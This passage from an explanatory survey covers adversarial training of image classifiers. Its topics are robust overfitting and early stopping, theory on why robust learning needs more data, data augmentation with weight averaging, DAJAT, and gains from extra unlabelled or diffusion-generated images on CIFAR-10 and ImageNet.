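In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate (which sets the size of the weight updates) after 100 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept improving the whole time. This is robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

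| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, they took a published robust network and simply kept training it.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting, as for catastrophic overfitting, is to stop training early and keep the weights from before robust accuracy fell. This helps because later updates improve the network's resistance to attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Clean accuracy is a poor basis for choosing which weights to keep, since Rebuffi and colleagues note that it continues to rise during robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues instead measured robust accuracy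 on 1,000 training images they had set aside. With a ResNet-18, the weights they chose this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the best weights on the test set itself.

Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over Mądry and colleagues' network. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES under 20-step PGD came from an early copy of the weights. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, while plain PGD training reached 57.7% when they stopped it early. TRADES may still have a small advantage. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) stopped both methods early and used stronger attacks. TRADES had 51.91% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for plain PGD training,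 but its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

It isn't clear why robust overfitting is so severe. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust test accuracy changed more smoothly but still fell after its peak. Wider networks reached higher peak accuracy, but the gap between peak and final accuracy remained.

Rice and colleagues tried data augmentation because it is a standard treatment for overfitting. Robust accuracy peaked at 53.3% and ended at 51.2% with Cutout, and peaked at 53.7% and ended at 50.9% with Mixup. Both methods reduced the decline after the peak, but neither peak was noticeably higher than that of the network trained with only crops and flips. Only extra unlabelled photographs raised the peak noticeably, to 59.8%.

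### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already given a theoretical reason to expect that new photographs would help. They studied a classification task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which each input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is an unknown vector with d entries of typical size 1, and z is Gaussian noise. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), so a single entry is weak evidence of the label, but the label is easy to identify from all the entries together.

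One labelled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with at most 1% error, with high probability. Robust learning is harder. If the attacker may change every entry by ε, then no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing unless the number of examples n is more than about

$$n \approx c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant c. For budgets up to ε = 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples (or one, if that is larger) is enough, so the lower bound is tight apart from the logarithm. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

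The case where d = 3,072, σ = 3 and each entry of θ is 1 or −1 shows where the extra requirement comes from. The simplest classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. New inputs from the positive class then score 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 550, so the sign of the score is almost always right. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the score is summed over all the coordinates.

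The noise in the weights doesn't cancel out under attack, because an attacker can shift every entry of the input by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With noise, the average absolute weight is about 2.5, so an attack with ε = 0.4 lowers the score by about 3,100 and half of the attacked inputs are misclassified. Averaging ten training examples removes much of the noise from the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,400, and the score stays seven standard deviations above zero.

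The proof that no better algorithm can avoid this depends on how much can be learned about θ from the training examples. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of θ has only small entries. If they are all smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. The attack uses one fixed perturbation per class and transfers to every classifier trained on that data.

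The theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, because it models data as Gaussian noise around two fixed vectors, which doesn't describe photographs, and it leaves its constants open. Schmidt and colleagues also give a second task, in which robustness requires no extra examples. Every entry is either 1 or −1, so rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are close to this case, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on them. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

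Their experiments on real images fit the Gaussian task better. On random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The attack was still necessary with more images, though. For almost every test budget, the networks trained against the largest perturbations were the most robust.

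The theorem concerns the number of independent examples. A flipped or cropped photograph is a variation on one already in the training set, so it probably helps less than a new photograph would.

### Augmentations that don't carry over

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which choices matter. They tested several augmentations that work well in ordinary training, including RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations without AutoAugment's long search. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255:

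| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with 500,000 extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| Crops, flips and occasional conversion to grey | 84.29% | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| The same with strong colour changes | 83.43% | 49.51% | 57.20% |

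AutoAugment gave the highest clean accuracy in the first column of results but lowered robust accuracy by 0.43 points, nearly twice the variation between repeated runs (0.23 points). RandAugment lowered robust accuracy by 3.43 points. Gowal and colleagues used default settings designed mainly for ImageNet and acknowledge that more tuning might help.

### Weight averaging

By 2021, three groups had tried stronger augmentation in adversarial training and found no benefit. Rebuffi and colleagues got one by adding weight averaging. After every update, the training program also updates a second set of weights θ′, a running average that it uses only for testing:

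$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates, or about ten epochs in their experiments.

An average of many networks can be better than any one of them if they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. With only random crops, the networks are not equally accurate, because robust overfitting makes each new set of weights worse than the last, which makes the average worse. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops, while the weights and the images the network gets wrong keep changing. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. On 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

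Averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions if the network's output changes almost linearly with its weights. The researchers argue that this is roughly true of adversarially trained networks. They also averaged the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks, which together had 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one alone. This implies that a single CutMix network without any averaging scored about 52.5%, slightly less than the 53.66% for random crops. CutMix therefore helped only when averaging combined the different solutions it produced.

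The effect of the average's length fits this explanation. With CutMix, a longer average always gave better results. With random crops, the best value of τ was 0.9925, and longer averages did worse because they included more of the overfitted weights.

On the largest network tested, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07% and clean accuracy from 86.02% to 87.25%. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose less, from 50.52% to 52.28%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a point. SVHN photographs often show several digits, so pasting in part of another image makes the label ambiguous.

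Mixup helped much less than CutMix, by 0.91 points on the WideResNet-28-10, and it worked best when the blended image was close to one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a useful augmentation must preserve fine local detail. Blending two photographs alters that detail everywhere, while pasting a patch leaves it intact on both sides of the edge. As further evidence, they report that inverting colours or reducing the number of colour levels made networks less robust.

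### Separate layers for strong augmentation

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, showed that colour and contrast changes can help too, if the network handles them separately. They explain the failures by noting that AutoAugment gives the network more varied images, which should reduce overfitting, but also makes the images less like the test set. In ordinary training, the first effect usually outweighs the second. An attack makes the second effect worse because it changes pixel values, and these differ greatly between a photograph and its recoloured copy even if both show the same cat. A network of limited size then has to resist two quite different sets of perturbations. In their tests on a ResNet-18, replacing crops and flips with AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11%.

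Their method, DAJAT, works as follows:

1. Make one copy of each image with crops and flips, and two copies with AutoAugment.
2. Attack each copy separately, with only two steps and a budget that grows during training.
3. Pass the simple and the strongly augmented copies through separate batch normalisation layers, with all the other weights shared.
4. Penalise the network if its predictions differ between the copies.
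5. At test time, use only the normalisation layers for crops and flips.

AdvProp separated clean and attacked images in the same way. Here, all the copies are attacked, and the separation is between mild and strong augmentation.

Robust accuracy depended heavily on the separate layers. In a version with three AutoAugment copies, a ResNet-18 had 51.81% robust accuracy with separate layers and 43.57% with shared ones. Clean accuracy was 86.7% in both cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the difference. With shared layers and no penalty for differing predictions, robust accuracy fell to 4.20%, even though training still included the attack.

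The next table compares DAJAT with TRADES-AWP, a strong version of TRADES that also perturbs the weights during training, on CIFAR-10. Both use weight averaging, and the scores are from AutoAttack.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES-AWP, 110 epochs | 80.41% | 49.67% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES-AWP, 200 epochs | 81.99% | 51.45% |
| ResNet-18 | DAJAT, 110 epochs | 85.99% | 51.48% |
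| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES-AWP, 110 epochs | 85.10% | 55.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES-AWP, 200 epochs | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DAJAT, 110 epochs | 88.90% | 56.96% |

Training the older method for longer removes much of DAJAT's advantage in robust accuracy, but DAJAT's clean accuracy stays about four points higher. DAJAT also improved by about a point on the ResNet-18 when trained for 200 epochs with more attack steps. The benefit was larger with less data. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, DAJAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 57.40% to 62.31%.

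### Unlabelled photographs

New photographs improve robust accuracy more than any of these augmentations. Gowal and colleagues used 500,000 images that other researchers had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the internet. An ordinary classifier labeled them, as in robust self-training. Adding these images to CIFAR-10 for adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% and clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. With a larger network, weight averaging and several smaller improvements, they reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.20% without the extra images.

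The extra photographs have to resemble those in the original task. Gowal and colleagues made their own selections by ranking the collection with a CIFAR-10 classifier and taking the highest-scoring images. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The lower-ranked half-million added to reach a million included more images that probably didn't belong to any of the ten classes.

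They also varied the strength of the attack used in training, both with and without the extra photographs. No version removes the attack completely, but the results help to separate the two contributions:

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
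| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

The photographs add between six and eight points in every row. Increasing the attack from one step to ten adds about 17 points in both columns, so the two contributions are nearly independent. A network trained with half a million extra photographs and a one-step attack was less robust than one trained with a ten-step attack and no extra photographs. From two steps upwards, however, adding the photographs improved robustness more than strengthening the attack any further.

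The one-step row may make the number of steps look more important than it is. The network in that row had only 70.31% clean accuracy without the extra photographs, which suggests that training collapsed early and that early stopping kept a version from before the collapse.

### Generated images

Large collections of suitable photographs are often unavailable, so researchers have tried making new images instead. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the weight-averaging work, used three image generators that had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training set. Images from a diffusion model helped the most:

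| Additions to adversarial training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| None (previous best without outside images) | 57.14% |
| CutMix and weight averaging | 60.07% |
| Diffusion-generated images | 63.58% |
| Generated images combined with augmentation | 64.20% |
| Outside photographs (Gowal and colleagues) | 65.87% |

A generator can help even when it is trained only on photographs the classifier already has. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest this is because of where the generated images lie relative to real ones. Using a measure of visual similarity, they found that images made with Mixup, Cutout or CutMix were nearly always closest to a training photograph. Ideally, a new image would be just as likely to be closest to a test photograph, which was roughly true of the outside photographs. A good generator can produce a new cat instead of another view of one in the training set. Most of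 the benefit of augmentation seems to overlap with that of generated images, since combining the two added only 0.62 points.

Better generators raised the scores further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and reported 70.69% on CIFAR-10, again without outside photographs. The WideResNet-94-16 on RobustBench's April 2026 list, trained with 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.71%.

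That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. They fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. The curves level off at about 90%, and the last percentage points before that would take an impractical amount of computation. The researchers then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer clearly showed their original class.

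The 90% figure is rough, because the human comparison was small and the curves extend far beyond any network trained so far. It also reflects the test as much as the networks. If a perturbation of up to 8/255 can sometimes change the true label of a 32 by 32 picture, then 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

All of these records come from adversarial training, so they don't show that generated images provide robustness by themselves. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* trained networks on generated images without an attack, and they still failed as the attacks used to test them became stronger. But its generators were much weaker than current diffusion models. Training the WideResNet-94-16 on the same 300 million images without an attack, then evaluating it with AutoAttack, would settle the question.

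### ImageNet and pretrained models

Progress on ImageNet is harder to compare, because the standard perturbation budget is half as large and the networks vary more in design. The best of the robust ImageNet networks described earlier has 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, so it still misclassifies nearly half of the attacked photographs, even though people would struggle to notice changes that small.

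Large pretrained models are trained on far more photographs than any of these experiments added, so they are a useful test of what data can do without adversarial training. Plain CLIP was trained on 400 million images but had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best robustly trained model in the same comparison averaged more than 40%.
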